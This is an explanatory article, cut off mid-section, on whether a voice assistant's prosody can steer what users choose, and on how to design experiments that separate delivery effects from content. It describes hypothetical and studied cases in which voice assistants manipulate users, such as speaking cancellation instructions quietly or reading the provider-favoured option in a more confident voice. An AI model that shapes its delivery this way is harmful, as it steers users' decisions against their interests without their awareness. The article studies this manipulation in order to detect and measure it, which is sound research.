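# Can the Way an AI Assistant Speaks Change What People Choose? Measuring Prosody Apart from Content

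## What is prosody, and why might it work as a dark pattern?

Prosody is the pitch, pace, loudness, pauses and stress of speech. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, and newer chatbots that talk, set the prosody of everything they say. People use them to order food, compare products and ask for advice, so some interface design researchers now ask whether prosody could steer what people choose.

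Suppose someone asks an assistant what to order for dinner, and it offers two meals. It reads "lentil curry with rice" briskly, with the pitch rising and falling, then "mushroom pasta with salad" slowly, with almost no change in pitch. A transcript would show two plain descriptions of about the same length. If more people order the curry than would have with the two readings swapped, the voice affected their choices. The delivery effect is this change in the probability of a choice when the words stay the same.

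### Delivery and content

Content means the words and their order, as a transcript would show them. Delivery is everything else in the sound, including prosody and timbre. Timbre is the quality that lets a listener tell two speakers apart when both talk at the same pitch, loudness and pace. Switching an assistant from one stock voice to another changes the timbre and usually the prosody too, while slowing down a single voice changes only the prosody.

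Pitch is what the listener hears. The physical quantity behind it is the fundamental frequency, or F0, the rate at which the voice vibrates, in hertz (Hz). *Voice analytics in the wild* (2023) puts adult women between 165 and 255 Hz and adult men between 85 and 155 Hz, and *The siren song of vocal fundamental frequency for romantic relationships* (2013) gives common averages of about 225 Hz and 120 Hz. Heard pitch does not rise in exact step with F0. Maas (2025), in *Text-to-Speech (TTS) Overview*, a Stanford lecture, gives one conversion, the mel scale, on which equal distances sound equal:

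mels = 1127 × ln(1 + F0 / 700)

By this formula, a rise of 20 Hz adds about 28 mels to a voice at 100 Hz and about 25 mels to a voice at 200 Hz. A designer who raises both voices by the same number of hertz therefore makes a slightly smaller audible change in the higher one.

Researchers often measure pace in syllables per second. In *Social evaluative implications of sensory adaptation to human voices* (2024), five young men read the same sentence at rates from 5.2 to 7.5 syllables a second. The sample is tiny, but the fastest reader was about 45 per cent quicker than the slowest, so the quick reading of the curry and the slow reading of the pasta could both fall within ordinary human variation. Pauses have a typical rhythm too. *Prosody*, an encyclopedia entry (Ferreira, 2026), cites estimates that spontaneous speech comes in phrases of roughly 1.6 to 3 seconds, about the time it takes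 to name one of the meals.

Delivery and content are not always separate. In Maas's example, "Legumes are a good source of vitamins", a speaker stresses "legumes" to answer which food is a good source and "vitamins" to answer what the food provides. A pause determines whether "I met Mary and Elena's mother" describes one person or two. In Mandarin, the F0 contour helps distinguish words, so part of the pitch belongs to the content. Filler sounds such as "uh" are a borderline case because some linguists treat them as prosody, as Ferreira notes, but a verbatim transcript would show them. An experimenter who moves the stress in a sentence may therefore have changed the message, and listeners who then choose differently may have understood something different.

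### How a machine comes by its delivery

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into synthetic speech. Maas divides the job into text analysis, which works out the words and sounds to produce, and waveform synthesis, which makes the audio. The system must also determine which words carry an accent, where the phrases break and how long each sound lasts, and it generates an F0 contour from these. Older systems did this with explicit settings, but some neural systems set the values implicitly and give the engineer no direct control. A TTS system could therefore read one meal more brightly than the other without anyone asking for it. A designer can't leave prosody out either, because every spoken option has some pitch and pace.

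In most assistants, TTS is the last of three steps. Speech recognition turns the user's request into text, a language model writes a reply, and the TTS system speaks it. Engineers call this a cascade, or a cascaded system. According to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), most practical spoken dialogue systems have this design, which makes each part easy to replace, though the delays add up. Only text passes between the parts, so the emotion and pace in the user's voice never reach the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out. *X-Talk* (2025) makes the same point about intonation and emphasis. In turn, the language model affects the sound of a reply only through its words and punctuation, unless the designers add prosodic commands to the text.

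A speech-to-speech model produces spoken output directly, generating words and delivery together. TASTE2 describes joint modelling of text and speech as the dominant approach in research, though cascades remain common in products. One version of *FireRedChat* (2025) is a hybrid, in which a single audio model takes in the user's speech and writes the reply, and a separate TTS system speaks it. The output stage is what matters for a study of prosody, because separate TTS lets a researcher keep the text of the dinner offer fixed and have the software read it in two ways. A speech-to-speech model told to sound livelier may also change the words.

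### Dark patterns and nudges

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards choices that benefit the provider at the users' expense. The familiar examples are visual, such as a cookie banner with a bright "accept" button and a pale "refuse" button. Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, prefer the term "deceptive design" and say that such designs can result from habit or faulty assumptions as well as from intent. Their opening example is Alexa, which let users subscribe to Amazon Prime by voice but directed them to a website when they asked to cancel. That design would work equally well in any tone of voice.

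"Nudge" is a wider term than "dark pattern", popularized by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge arranges a choice so that one option becomes predictably more likely, while the others stay open and cost no more than before. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging. An assistant that reads out the curry option in a livelier voice is also nudging if the voice makes people more likely to order it. A measured shift in orders would not show whether the reading is also a dark pattern, because that depends on facts outside the audio, above all who gains from the extra orders and at whose expense. The legal tests add their own conditions.

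Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* that this kind of design is easy to hide in a voice. Listeners are less likely to notice a change of tone than a misleading button, and they tend to treat a voice as a social partner, which makes them less guarded. Current synthesis can also make fine adjustments to a voice while keeping it natural. These are reasons to look for an effect, but they don't show that one exists. Detection is also a practical problem because text logs omit tone. A screenshot preserves a lopsided banner, but a text log of the dinner conversation would preserve only two unobjectionable descriptions.

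### The spoken menu

Speech also differs from a screen in ways unrelated to tone. A diner can look back at the first dish on a printed menu, but has to remember it when the menu is read aloud. Munz (2025), in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, describes studies with the marketing researcher Vicki Morwitz, involving more than 4,000 participants, in which this difference changed decisions. In one, people reordering snack bars learned that their usual product was unavailable and were offered a plainly better substitute, with larger bars, better nutrition and higher ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it did so significantly less often, apparently because they could not keep track of the comparison. *Not-so Easy Listening*, the pair's paper on fifteen experiments, reports that listeners are more likely than readers to choose recommended items and also more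 likely to put off choosing.

Park, Han and Sela (2026), in *Splurging with Alexa*, found an apparently opposite effect, in which voice led people to choose a more expensive option. Participants bought an imaginary iPad and chose between slow delivery for $2.75 and fast delivery for $11.75. With a voicebot, 51.9 per cent chose fast delivery, against 23.8 per cent with a text chatbot that followed the same script and 23.2 per cent on a webpage. In a similar study with boxes of chocolates, voicebot users later recognised fewer of the prices than webpage users (1.35 correct answers on average against 2.47) but did equally well on the flavours. The two sets of results are consistent because in both cases listeners gave less weight to the numbers that required arithmetic, which described the advantages of the snack bars and the price of the delivery.

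None of this is an effect of prosody, because every comparison is between voice and text. One result even suggests that the sound itself doesn't matter. Reese (2023), in *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*, reports on experiments by Shwetha Mariadassou, Chris Bechler and Jonathan Levav in which people followed spoken recommendations somewhat more often than written ones. When the researchers made each written word vanish shortly after it appeared, people followed the written recommendations just as often as the spoken ones. Any claim about pitch or pace therefore needs a comparison between two voices, because comparing a voice with ordinary text also changes how much people have to hold in memory.

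### What experts and users thought

Owens and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to study deceptive design in voice interfaces. They began with a panel of experts, who were the six co-authors themselves. The panel generated examples with the help of a French data-protection authority's list of eighteen deceptive patterns, and drew out six properties of voice that a designer could exploit. Five of these concern the structure of the conversation and its setting:

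- a service can push some tasks off to a website or app;
- users cannot easily discover which commands exist;
- a speaker fills a room, so people nearby cannot look away from it;
- users may not know which company's app is talking;
- the conversation runs in one direction and is costly to restart.

The remaining property is delivery. The panel listed volume, pitch, rate, fluency, pronunciation, articulation and emphasis as dimensions a voice interface could control to favour an option. By analogy with the cookie banner, they imagined a smart speaker that presents the setting that collects the most data loudly or clearly, and the private one quietly or fast. They also pointed to infomercial narrators who hurry through the conditions at the end.

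Owens and colleagues then surveyed 93 smart-speaker users in the United States in May 2022. They wrote twelve short scenarios, one deceptive and one harmless for each property, and gave each participant three at random. Participants read their own lines aloud, played synthetic audio of the assistant's replies, and rated how "problematic" the exchange was. They rated the deceptive scenarios problematic or very problematic 41 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the harmless ones. Another 44 per cent of the ratings for deceptive scenarios were on the unproblematic side of the scale.

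Only one pair of scenarios changes the delivery alone. In both versions, a user asks to cancel a premium membership, and the assistant uses the same words to list the benefits, explain how to keep them and then explain how to cancel. In the deceptive version, it speaks the cancelling instructions quietly. The quiet version was rated problematic or very problematic by 37.5 per cent of participants, against 25 per cent for the version spoken at an even volume. With 20 to 25 people per scenario, that is a difference between nine and six people out of 24. One participant noticed that the "ad" part was louder than the answer. Another noticed the same drop in volume but did not object, because they had understood what the assistant said.

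These results are opinions about fairness. Nobody in the survey cancelled or kept a real membership, so the study cannot show whether volume changes what people choose. It did not test pitch or pace, and Zhang and colleagues observe that it dealt mostly with content. Owens and colleagues leave the effect on users' decisions to later work. Still, it is suggestive that some participants called the assistant "sassy" or resentful in a scenario that was not designed to use tone. The wording may have caused this as much as the voice did, since one of them singled out the phrase "that app".

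### From sound to choice

**Attention.** Speakers use pitch movement and stress to mark what matters, which Ferreira describes as guiding listeners' attention. Listeners also can't slow the speech down to focus on a dull stretch. *How Does Listening Versus Reading Alter Consumers' Interpretations of News*, which covers nine experiments and 14,744 participants, found that listeners attend selectively to the more emotionally arousing parts of a story and so form different impressions than readers do. The arousal in those experiments came from the content. A lively voice might draw attention to the curry in a similar way, but that is an extrapolation.

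**Ease of understanding.** Phrase breaks and pitch movements help people follow a sentence. Mohsenin (2024) explains in *Less Explored Aspects of Disfluency* that when something is hard to process, people tend to judge the product less favorably. A description spoken with badly placed breaks could therefore make a meal seem worse. In an experiment with synthetic voices in decision-making tasks, *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) also linked a voice's influence to perceived qualities that included ease of understanding. Very fast speech can hinder understanding, and it leaves people less able to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

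**Liking.** Zhang and colleagues review studies in which a happy voice affected how trustworthy a speaker seemed, and an empathetic voice made listeners feel closer to it. The worry is that such trust has little to do with competence. Smit Desai, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users*, describes users who trust an agent because they feel emotionally connected to it, rather than because they are confident in its abilities. Most of the studies in this group measured attitudes towards the voice, which don't necessarily affect what people choose.

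**Inferred confidence** is the route with the most developed theory. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people sound more confident when they speak faster, louder, at a lower pitch and with a falling tone at the end of the sentence. In one experiment, the researchers digitally raised or lowered a speaker's pitch. Some listeners sat in a quiet room and felt responsible for their answers. Others had to keep an eight-digit number in mind and believed that nobody was likely to read what they wrote. Both groups found the lower voice more confident, and this made them more favourable to the message. The distracted listeners seem to have taken confidence as a direct reason to agree. The attentive listeners became more favourable because the confident voice led them to have more positive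 thoughts about the message.

Remembering a spoken menu also takes up memory, so people who shop by voice probably often listen more like the distracted group. The effect on attentive listeners is harder to predict. In another experiment in the review, a low, fast voice improved attitudes towards a course in public speaking, where a confident speaker is some evidence that the course works, but not towards a course in photography. A confident voice can also make people surer of what they already think, including their objections, and listeners who suspect that the voice is swaying them may overcorrect. These experiments used recorded human speakers and measured attitudes, so they don't show whether people attribute confidence to a machine or whether doing so changes what they order.

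The routes sometimes predict different effects. Guyer and colleagues describe an advertisement for a bank card in which the experimenters changed one property of the speaker's voice at a time. Listeners with little stake in the topic preferred the faster and the louder readings, as expected, but they also preferred the reading with less variation in pitch. This suggests that describing the curry at a brisk pace should make people more likely to choose it, but that the lively pitch should make them less likely to, whereas the attention account predicts that lively pitch should help. Because the dinner example changes pace and pitch together, extra curry orders could not show which of them was responsible.

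## What would show that delivery, and not content, changed a choice?

An experimenter can write the delivery effect as a difference between two probabilities. Let c stand for the content, d1 for a lively reading and d0 for a flat one. The effect is then

P(choice | c, d1) − P(choice | c, d0)

Each term is the probability that someone orders the curry after hearing its description, c, in one of the two readings. A person can hear the menu for the first time only once, so the experimenter randomly assigns each person to one reading and compares the groups. The delivery effect is an average, so it is zero if the lively reading persuades some diners to order the curry and puts off equally many others, even though the voice changed what they ordered.

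The content effect keeps the reading the same and changes the words:

P(choice | c1, d) − P(choice | c0, d)

Damann, Knox and Lucas (2024), in *A Framework for Studying Causal Effects of Speech Style*, apply the same logic to political speeches. They split an utterance into its transcript, its sound and its silent video, and ask how a voter would have judged the speaker if only one of these had been different. Researchers can rarely answer that question from recordings of ordinary speech, because speakers change their delivery with their topic. In his 2012 campaign speeches, Barack Obama varied his pitch and loudness more when he talked about religion and the economy, so comparing audience reactions across topics would mix the effects of topic and delivery.

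### Why there may be no single effect of prosody

Suppose an assistant offers the curry in one of two wordings. The figures below are invented, and show how many people order it.

| Words | Flat reading | Lively reading | Delivery effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lentil curry with rice" | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| "Lentil curry with rice, half price today" | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The lively reading helps the plain description and does nothing for the discounted one. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as the difference between the two delivery effects, which is 10 points here. The average delivery effect, 5 points, is wrong for both wordings. When content and delivery interact, prosody has no single effect, so a researcher can only report the effect of a particular reading on a particular offer. In a real example that Guyer and colleagues describe, a confident voice helped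 the public speaking course but not the photography course.

Interactions also limit how far researchers can correct for small differences in wording. Damann and colleagues searched 100 speeches by Obama and Mitt Romney for lines the candidates repeated, and chose 29 pairs with identical or nearly identical wording but audibly different delivery. One pair matched exactly. On 1 November 2012, Obama used a deliberate tone in Boulder and an emphatic one in Green Bay for the same sentence about putting Americans back to work. Of the voters who compared the videos, 72 per cent thought he seemed more like a strong leader in the emphatic version. Other voters heard only the audio, and they preferred one version by more than 35 percentage points on each of eight questions.

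Most of the paired recordings differed by a few words, so Damann and colleagues had some people read the transcripts while others listened, and subtracted the readers' preference from the listeners'. After the 2012 attack on the US consulate in Benghazi, Obama gave one animated and one halting version of the same passage. Readers had no significant preference between the wordings, but listeners were 40 points more likely to call the animated version the more inspiring one. The subtraction is valid only if words and delivery don't interact. Damann and colleagues think this is unlikely in general, though it may be roughly true when the wordings differ so little. Comparing two TTS readings of the same text doesn't require this assumption.

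An interaction can also appear on one scale and not on another. Researchers usually model choices in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a dish is chosen. Adding 0.42 to the log-odds raises a dish chosen 50 per cent of the time to about 60 per cent, but one chosen 90 per cent of the time to only about 93. The voice therefore had a larger effect on the less popular dish in percentage points, but the same effect on both in log-odds. It is best to choose the scale before collecting the data and to report the percentages as well.

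### A counterbalanced test of two meals

Suppose the assistant offers a menu of two meals, X in a lively voice and Y in a flat one, and 70 per cent of people choose X. The lively voice may have swayed them, or they may simply prefer X. In log-odds, 70 per cent is 0.85, which is the sum of X's appeal relative to Y and whatever the lively voice adds. Infinitely many pairs of numbers have that sum. The table shows four of them, with the result each would give if the voices were swapped.

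| X's own appeal | Effect of the lively voice | Share choosing X when Y has the lively voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.42 | +0.42 | 50% |
| 0 | +0.85 | 30% |
| 1.27 | −0.42 | 84% |

In the last row, the lively voice makes people less likely to choose X, but 70 per cent still choose it because it is so much more popular than Y.

Counterbalancing means giving each option each voice equally often. Half the listeners hear X in the lively voice, and the other half hear Y in it. Say that 50 per cent choose X in the second arrangement, which is a log-odds of 0. Then:

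appeal + voice = 0.85  
appeal − voice = 0

Both unknowns are therefore 0.42. If the voices were equal, X's own appeal would give it about 60 per cent of the orders. The lively voice raises X's share to 70 per cent when X has it and lowers it to 50 per cent when Y has it.

A simpler check on the same data, without logarithms, is to average how often people chose the meal with the lively voice in the two arrangements. They chose it 70 per cent of the time in one and 50 per cent in the other, an average of 60 per cent. If the voice made no difference, this average would be exactly 50 per cent, however popular X was.

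The figure of 60 per cent for equal voices is an inference, because nobody in this experiment heard both meals read the same way. The inference is valid only if a lively reading helps Y as much as it helps X. A third group that heard both meals read the same way would test this.

### One speaker, one change at a time

Counterbalancing cancels the appeal of the meals, but it doesn't identify which property of the voice mattered. If the two readings come from different stock voices, timbre may be responsible. Damann and colleagues had ten actors read the same scripts in the same set of styles, and listeners were still considerably more willing to vote for some actors than for others. Unfamiliarity can matter too. In five preregistered experiments with 3,684 adults, *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) found that people rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice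 was neither clearly male nor clearly female, and the best explanation was that they had seldom heard such voices. Comparing stock voices can show a company which one sells more, but to learn about prosody, researchers need to change only how a single voice speaks.

Several features of speech tend to change together. Damann and colleagues asked actors to read six scripts fast or slowly, and in a monotonous or modulated voice. The actors said a fast monotone would not sound convincing, and measurements showed that they could not change one aspect of their speech without changing others. The researchers therefore used software to raise or lower the average pitch and loudness of each recording. Combining all four changes gave 16 versions of each script per actor, or 960 recordings in total. Each participant heard six recordings, one per script, and rated how likely they were to vote for the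 speaker. Modulation and speed had sizeable effects on these ratings, while average pitch and loudness had little effect. Researchers who measured only average pitch, the most common measure in this field, could have concluded that delivery hardly matters.

"Modulated" speech still combines several changes, because the actors produced it in their own ways. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) separated the features further with one synthetic voice. They told a TTS model in plain English to speak fast or slowly, loudly or softly, and with varied or flat pitch, in all eight combinations. The model did not follow these instructions precisely, so they generated 100 candidates for every sentence and combination, measured them all, and kept the ones that differed strongly in the intended feature and hardly at all in the others. In the final set, the intended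 differences were between 0.8 and 1.8 standard deviations and the unintended ones were below 0.25.

Sixty-six listeners then rated the sentences for sarcasm. Loud readings sounded more sarcastic than soft ones, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while speed and pitch variation had no detectable effect of their own. If the loud readings had also been the slow ones, nobody could have known which feature was responsible. The method guarantees only that the features Li and colleagues measured varied independently of each other. They found no differences in two measures of voice quality, but an instruction to speak "almost like mumbling to yourself" could change a voice in other ways.

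Their result also matters for what counts as the same content. If an assistant says "excellent value" sarcastically, the transcript is unchanged but the listener hears the opposite message. The words can be uncertain too. *Mmm whatcha say?* (2024) randomly varied the pitch and speed of recordings with an ambiguous word over 250 trials and asked listeners which of two words they had heard, such as "pill" or "peel". Before a choice experiment, researchers can ask a separate group to write down what the assistant said and what it meant. If the answers differ between the readings, the researchers need to make new readings.

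### Speech that is harder to follow

A slow, flat or very fast reading may also take more effort to listen to. In two experiments, *Can a noisy venue be bad for comedy?* found that people judged the same jokes by the same comedian less funny when the recording had café noise behind it. Such effects can occur even when listeners catch every word. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, studied the sound quality of voices on calls. Their participants rated a job candidate more favourably when the audio was clear than when it was distorted but still comprehensible, according to Barnstone (2025) in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*. A transcription test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The readings should also match in sound quality and in how natural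 and easy to follow listeners find them.

In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) show how to test altered speech before an experiment. They studied whether an assistant could influence people's consent to an app's use of their data by saying either "Decline" or "Accept" faster in the sentence "Please choose Decline or Accept". Their text-to-speech system predicts how long each speech sound should last, so they could shorten one word without changing the rest of the sentence. Before the experiment, 20 people rated the naturalness of versions in which either word was spoken at 60, 80, 85, 110 or 120 per cent of its normal speed. In another test, 26 people tried to tell the altered versions from the original.

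Slowing "Accept" made it sound significantly less natural, but speeding up either word did not. At least 40 per cent of listeners could not identify the original when the increase was 10 per cent, so the researchers used 20 per cent. Listeners were worse at detecting changes to "Decline", so applying the same percentage change to two options does not guarantee that the changes will be equally audible.

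### Order, sentences and voices

People who hear a list sometimes favour the last item because they remember it best. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite a finding that this happens in about 19 per cent of spoken questions with two answers. They judged that rare enough to keep "Decline" before "Accept" for everyone. Since the order was the same in every condition, it can't explain a difference between conditions, but the results may hold only for that order. If a shopping test always put the lively voice last, however, researchers couldn't separate the effect of voice from the effect of position. They can avoid this by counterbalancing both, which takes four versions of the menu, with X first or second and read in the lively or the flat voice.

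When participants make several choices, one voice may also affect how they hear the next. For example, a flat voice may seem duller after a lively one. Random order prevents this from favouring one condition, and researchers can look for it by comparing early answers with late ones. Damann and colleagues did so in their experiment with actors and found no sign of a problem.

A study is also weak if it tests only one pair of sentences in one voice. If a lively reading leads more people to choose "lentil curry with rice", the effect may depend on how that phrase sounds when the pitch moves. Ten thousand more listeners would make the estimate for that phrase more precise but wouldn't show that it applies to any other. Li and colleagues recorded 24 sentences in all eight readings and divided them into eight lists, so that every participant heard each sentence once and each reading three times,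 but they used only one voice. Damann and colleagues used ten speakers but only six scripts, and they warn that ten speakers are too few for firm conclusions about differences between men and women.

The analysis has to reflect this structure, because 20 answers from one person are not as informative as one answer from each of 20 people. The usual tool for choices is mixed-effects logistic regression. For listener i and menu j, a suitable model is

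log-odds of choosing X = a + b·v + g·o + uᵢ + wⱼ + (sᵢ + tⱼ)·v

Here v is +1 when X has the lively voice and −1 when Y has it, and o is +1 or −1 depending on which meal comes first. The number a is the average appeal of X, b is the voice effect from the worked example, and g is the effect of order. The remaining terms are random effects, which describe how much listeners and menus differ from the average:

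- uᵢ and wⱼ allow some listeners and some menus to favour X more than others do;
- sᵢ and tⱼ allow the voice to have more influence on some listeners, and with some menus, than on others.

Leaving out sᵢ and tⱼ means assuming that the voice effect is the same for every person and menu, which can make b look more certain than it is. Li and colleagues used the equivalent model for ratings and included only terms like uᵢ and wⱼ. Estimating how much the effect varies between menus requires more than one menu.

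### Deciding on the analysis in advance

A researcher who measures many outcomes will find some differences by luck. Damann and colleagues used 29 pairs of campaign lines and eight questions, which makes 232 possible comparisons for sound alone. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 12 of these would be significant even if delivery had no effect. They therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, and the results for several lines remained significant.

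They also report that delivery changed the choice between two versions by 11.4 percentage points on average. This appears to be the average size of the differences, regardless of which version people preferred. With roughly 80 listeners for each pair, chance alone would produce an average of about four points or more. The evidence for an effect is strong, but the effect is probably somewhat smaller than 11.4 points.

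In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcome, sample size and rules for excluding participants before they collect data, so that they can't pick the most favourable analysis later. Leschanowsky and colleagues preregistered their study of "Accept" and "Decline". When they began the analysis, they noticed that some participants had spent less than 18 seconds on a page with an 18-second recording, and added a rule to exclude them. Together with the planned attention checks, this reduced the sample from 629 to 594. The rule is sensible, since those people cannot have heard the whole request, but the researchers added it after they had the data. In such cases, reporting the result both with and without the excluded participants removes any doubt.

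### How many people a test needs

Small effects need large samples. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. To compare two groups in which the true shares are p1 and p2, with p̄ as their average, the number of people required in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

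The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold and 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. Distinguishing 70 per cent from 50 per cent, as in the worked example, takes about 93 people per group. Halving the difference multiplies the sample by about four, so distinguishing 60 from 50 per cent takes about 388 people per group, and 55 from 50 takes about 1,565.

Many studies of voice are too small to detect small shifts in choice. Leschanowsky and colleagues calculated that their first experiment, which compared spoken with written requests, needed 269 participants to detect a "medium" effect on ratings. On the conventional scale for percentages, a medium effect is a shift from 50 to about 74 per cent. A change of tone is unlikely to move orders that far, and an experiment designed to detect a medium effect would usually miss a shift of five percentage points.

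An experiment can use fewer people if it swaps the voices between two meals. The swap takes the advantage away from one meal and gives it to the other, so it moves choices about twice as far as changing one reading. Asking each person to choose from several menus also helps, although the gain is less than proportional to the number of extra answers. Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference between two delivery effects, takes more people. With one choice per person, detecting a five-point difference takes about 3,130 people in each of four groups, or more than 12,000 in all.

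### Showing that there is no effect

A non-significant result does not show that delivery has no effect. Suppose 52 of 100 people order the curry after the lively reading and 50 of 100 after the flat one. The estimated effect is two percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −12 to +16. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect large enough to matter to a restaurant.

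To support a claim of no effect, researchers use an equivalence test. They first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, say five percentage points in either direction. They then check whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5, which would rule out effects that large. If delivery makes no difference, a study needs about 1,710 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the test.

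The margin depends on what is at stake. A shift of five percentage points may be negligible to one diner, but a company that takes a million orders a day would profit from a one-point shift. Ruling out a one-point effect would take roughly 43,000 people per group, so an ordinary laboratory study that finds "no effect" can rule out only a large one.

### What a change of voice is worth in money

Log-odds are hard to judge by themselves. Expressing the delivery effect as a price makes it easier to compare with the content of the offer. The experimenter varies the price of the meals at random as well as the voice, and estimates both effects in the same model. Suppose each extra euro lowers the log-odds of choosing a meal by 0.5, and the lively reading raises them by 0.2. Then

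0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40

and the lively reading is worth as much as a price cut of 40 cents. This is also the effect that takes a meal from 50 to 55 per cent, so an experiment with two groups of 1,565 people would be just large enough to detect it. The voice effect of 0.42 in the worked example would be worth about 85 cents.

The conversion depends on the price coefficient as much as on the voice. Park and colleagues found that spoken prices are easier to forget. If listeners give prices only half as much weight, the coefficient becomes −0.25 and the same reading is worth 80 cents, although the voice is no more persuasive. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the price coefficient from the same spoken menus, preferably with people who spend real money. The conversion also becomes unstable when listeners largely ignore the price, because it then divides by a coefficient close to zero.

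### Speech without words

Speech scientists can remove content more directly by filtering a recording until nobody can understand it, like a conversation heard through a wall. This works because recognising words depends heavily on high frequencies, while F0 is comparatively low. According to *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, listeners can identify almost no words once a filter removes sound above 500 Hz, but the filter preserves pitch, rhythm and changes in loudness.

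*Surgeons' tone of voice* (Ambady, LaPlante and colleagues, 2002) used such a filter to study malpractice claims, with recordings of 57 surgeons talking to patients during routine visits. Of the surgeons, 36 had faced at least two claims and the rest had faced none. For each surgeon, the researchers took ten seconds from the beginning and ten from the end of two visits. Six students rated the clips with the words intelligible, and six others rated the filtered versions. None of the students knew which surgeons had faced claims.

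Surgeons who sounded more dominant in the filtered clips were more likely to have faced claims. Each additional point of rated dominance multiplied the odds by 2.74, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.16 to 6.43. Surgeons who sounded more concerned or anxious had lower odds. These figures adjust for ratings of the intelligible clips and for what earlier researchers had coded in the full conversations.

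The study shows that tone of voice carries information even without the words, but not that tone led anyone to sue. The claims came before the recordings, so being sued may have changed how the surgeons spoke, although Ambady and colleagues doubt that it would make them sound more dominant. The sample is also small for a model with seven predictors, as the wide interval suggests.

Filtering can't replace the choice experiment, because people can't choose a dish from a description they can't understand, but it can help explain a result. If people order more curry after the lively reading, a separate group could hear both readings filtered and say which sounds more confident or more pleasant. Filtered speech is unlike anything people normally listen to, a limitation that *Perception in Black and White* notes in research on how listeners guess a speaker's ethnicity. The filter also removes some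 of the timbre and keeps part of the vowel sounds, so what remains is only approximately prosody.

### Letting chance find the pattern

The experiments so far compare readings that a researcher devised in advance, and intuitions about intonation can be wrong. English speakers tend to associate yes-or-no questions with a rising tone, but *CLEESE* cites an analysis of 216 recorded questions in which the most common tone for this type was a fall. Reverse correlation avoids relying on such intuitions by varying the prosody at random, collecting many judgements, and inferring which pattern produced them.

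In *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation* (2018), Ponsot, Burred and colleagues applied this method to the French word "bonjour". They recorded one man and one woman, flattened the pitch of each recording, and then shifted it up or down at random at six points in the word. The shifts were typically up to 70 cents (100 cents make one semitone), or about 5 Hz for a voice at 120 Hz. Participants heard about 700 pairs of variants in each of two sessions. For each pair, 21 people chose the more dominant voice, and another 23 chose the more trustworthy one.

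At each point in the word, the researchers subtracted the average pitch of the rejected versions from the average pitch of the chosen ones. Where pitch had no influence on the judgement, the random shifts cancel out and the difference is close to zero. For dominance, the difference fell gradually over both syllables, and for trustworthiness it rose quickly on the second.

In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) randomised pitch, loudness and duration together in invented words, and asked 20 French speakers which of two versions sounded more certain. Speech sounded more certain when it was faster, started more loudly and fell in pitch at the end. Average pitch made no reliable difference. The movement of pitch may therefore matter more than its level, which qualifies the link between a low voice and confidence that Guyer and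 colleagues describe. The judgements were also noisy, as listeners gave the same answer only 70 per cent of the time when a pair was repeated without warning, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In principle, researchers could ask "Which meal would you order?" instead of "Which voice sounds more certain?" The difficulty is the number of trials, because someone who has chosen between the same two meals 700 times is no longer making an ordinary choice. *A simple psychophysical procedure separates representational and noise components* reduces the number to 150 per person for a judgement about questions and statements, but that is still a lot of times to choose between the same two meals. Researchers could instead collect a few choices from each of several thousand people, but they would then learn only about the average listener.

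A pattern found in this way still needs a test on new sentences. Ponsot and colleagues applied their two pitch patterns to fresh recordings of "bonjour" and to other two-syllable words, then played the results to new listeners. The dominance pattern made speakers sound more dominant in both sets, though less so in the other words. The trustworthiness pattern had no significant effect on the other words, perhaps because a quick rise has to fit the syllables of the particular word.

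## Do people choose differently when different synthetic voices read the options?

Two experiments resemble the curry and pasta example. Dubiel and colleagues had English-speaking synthetic voices read out pairs of meals, and Zhang and colleagues had Mandarin-speaking ones recommend products and answer factual questions. In both experiments, people chose some options more often when a particular voice read them. However, the voices differed in much more than prosody, and the sizes of the effects need careful interpretation.

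### Three voices and four pairs of meals

Dubiel and colleagues used three American male voices. "Joey" is a standard Amazon voice made by concatenative synthesis, which joins short pieces of recorded speech. "Les" and "William" come from TorToiSe, an open-source system in which a neural network generates the sound. The researchers chose TorToiSe, although it was too slow for a commercial assistant, because they wanted voices that were as expressive and lifelike as possible.

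The researchers asked ChatGPT for pairs of meal descriptions that were alike in diet and in how healthy they seemed, with no more than twelve words per meal. One pair was "Grilled chicken with roasted vegetables and quinoa pilaf" and "Grilled cod with steamed asparagus and wild rice medley". They discarded recordings with mispronunciations or clicks and kept four pairs for the choice study.

Before that, 50 people in the United States took a listening test. They heard five sentences in all three voices and rated each recording from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to understand, how enjoyable it was and how well it suited an assistant that suggests food. The ratings below are each listener's total over the five sentences, averaged across listeners, so they can range from 5 to 25.

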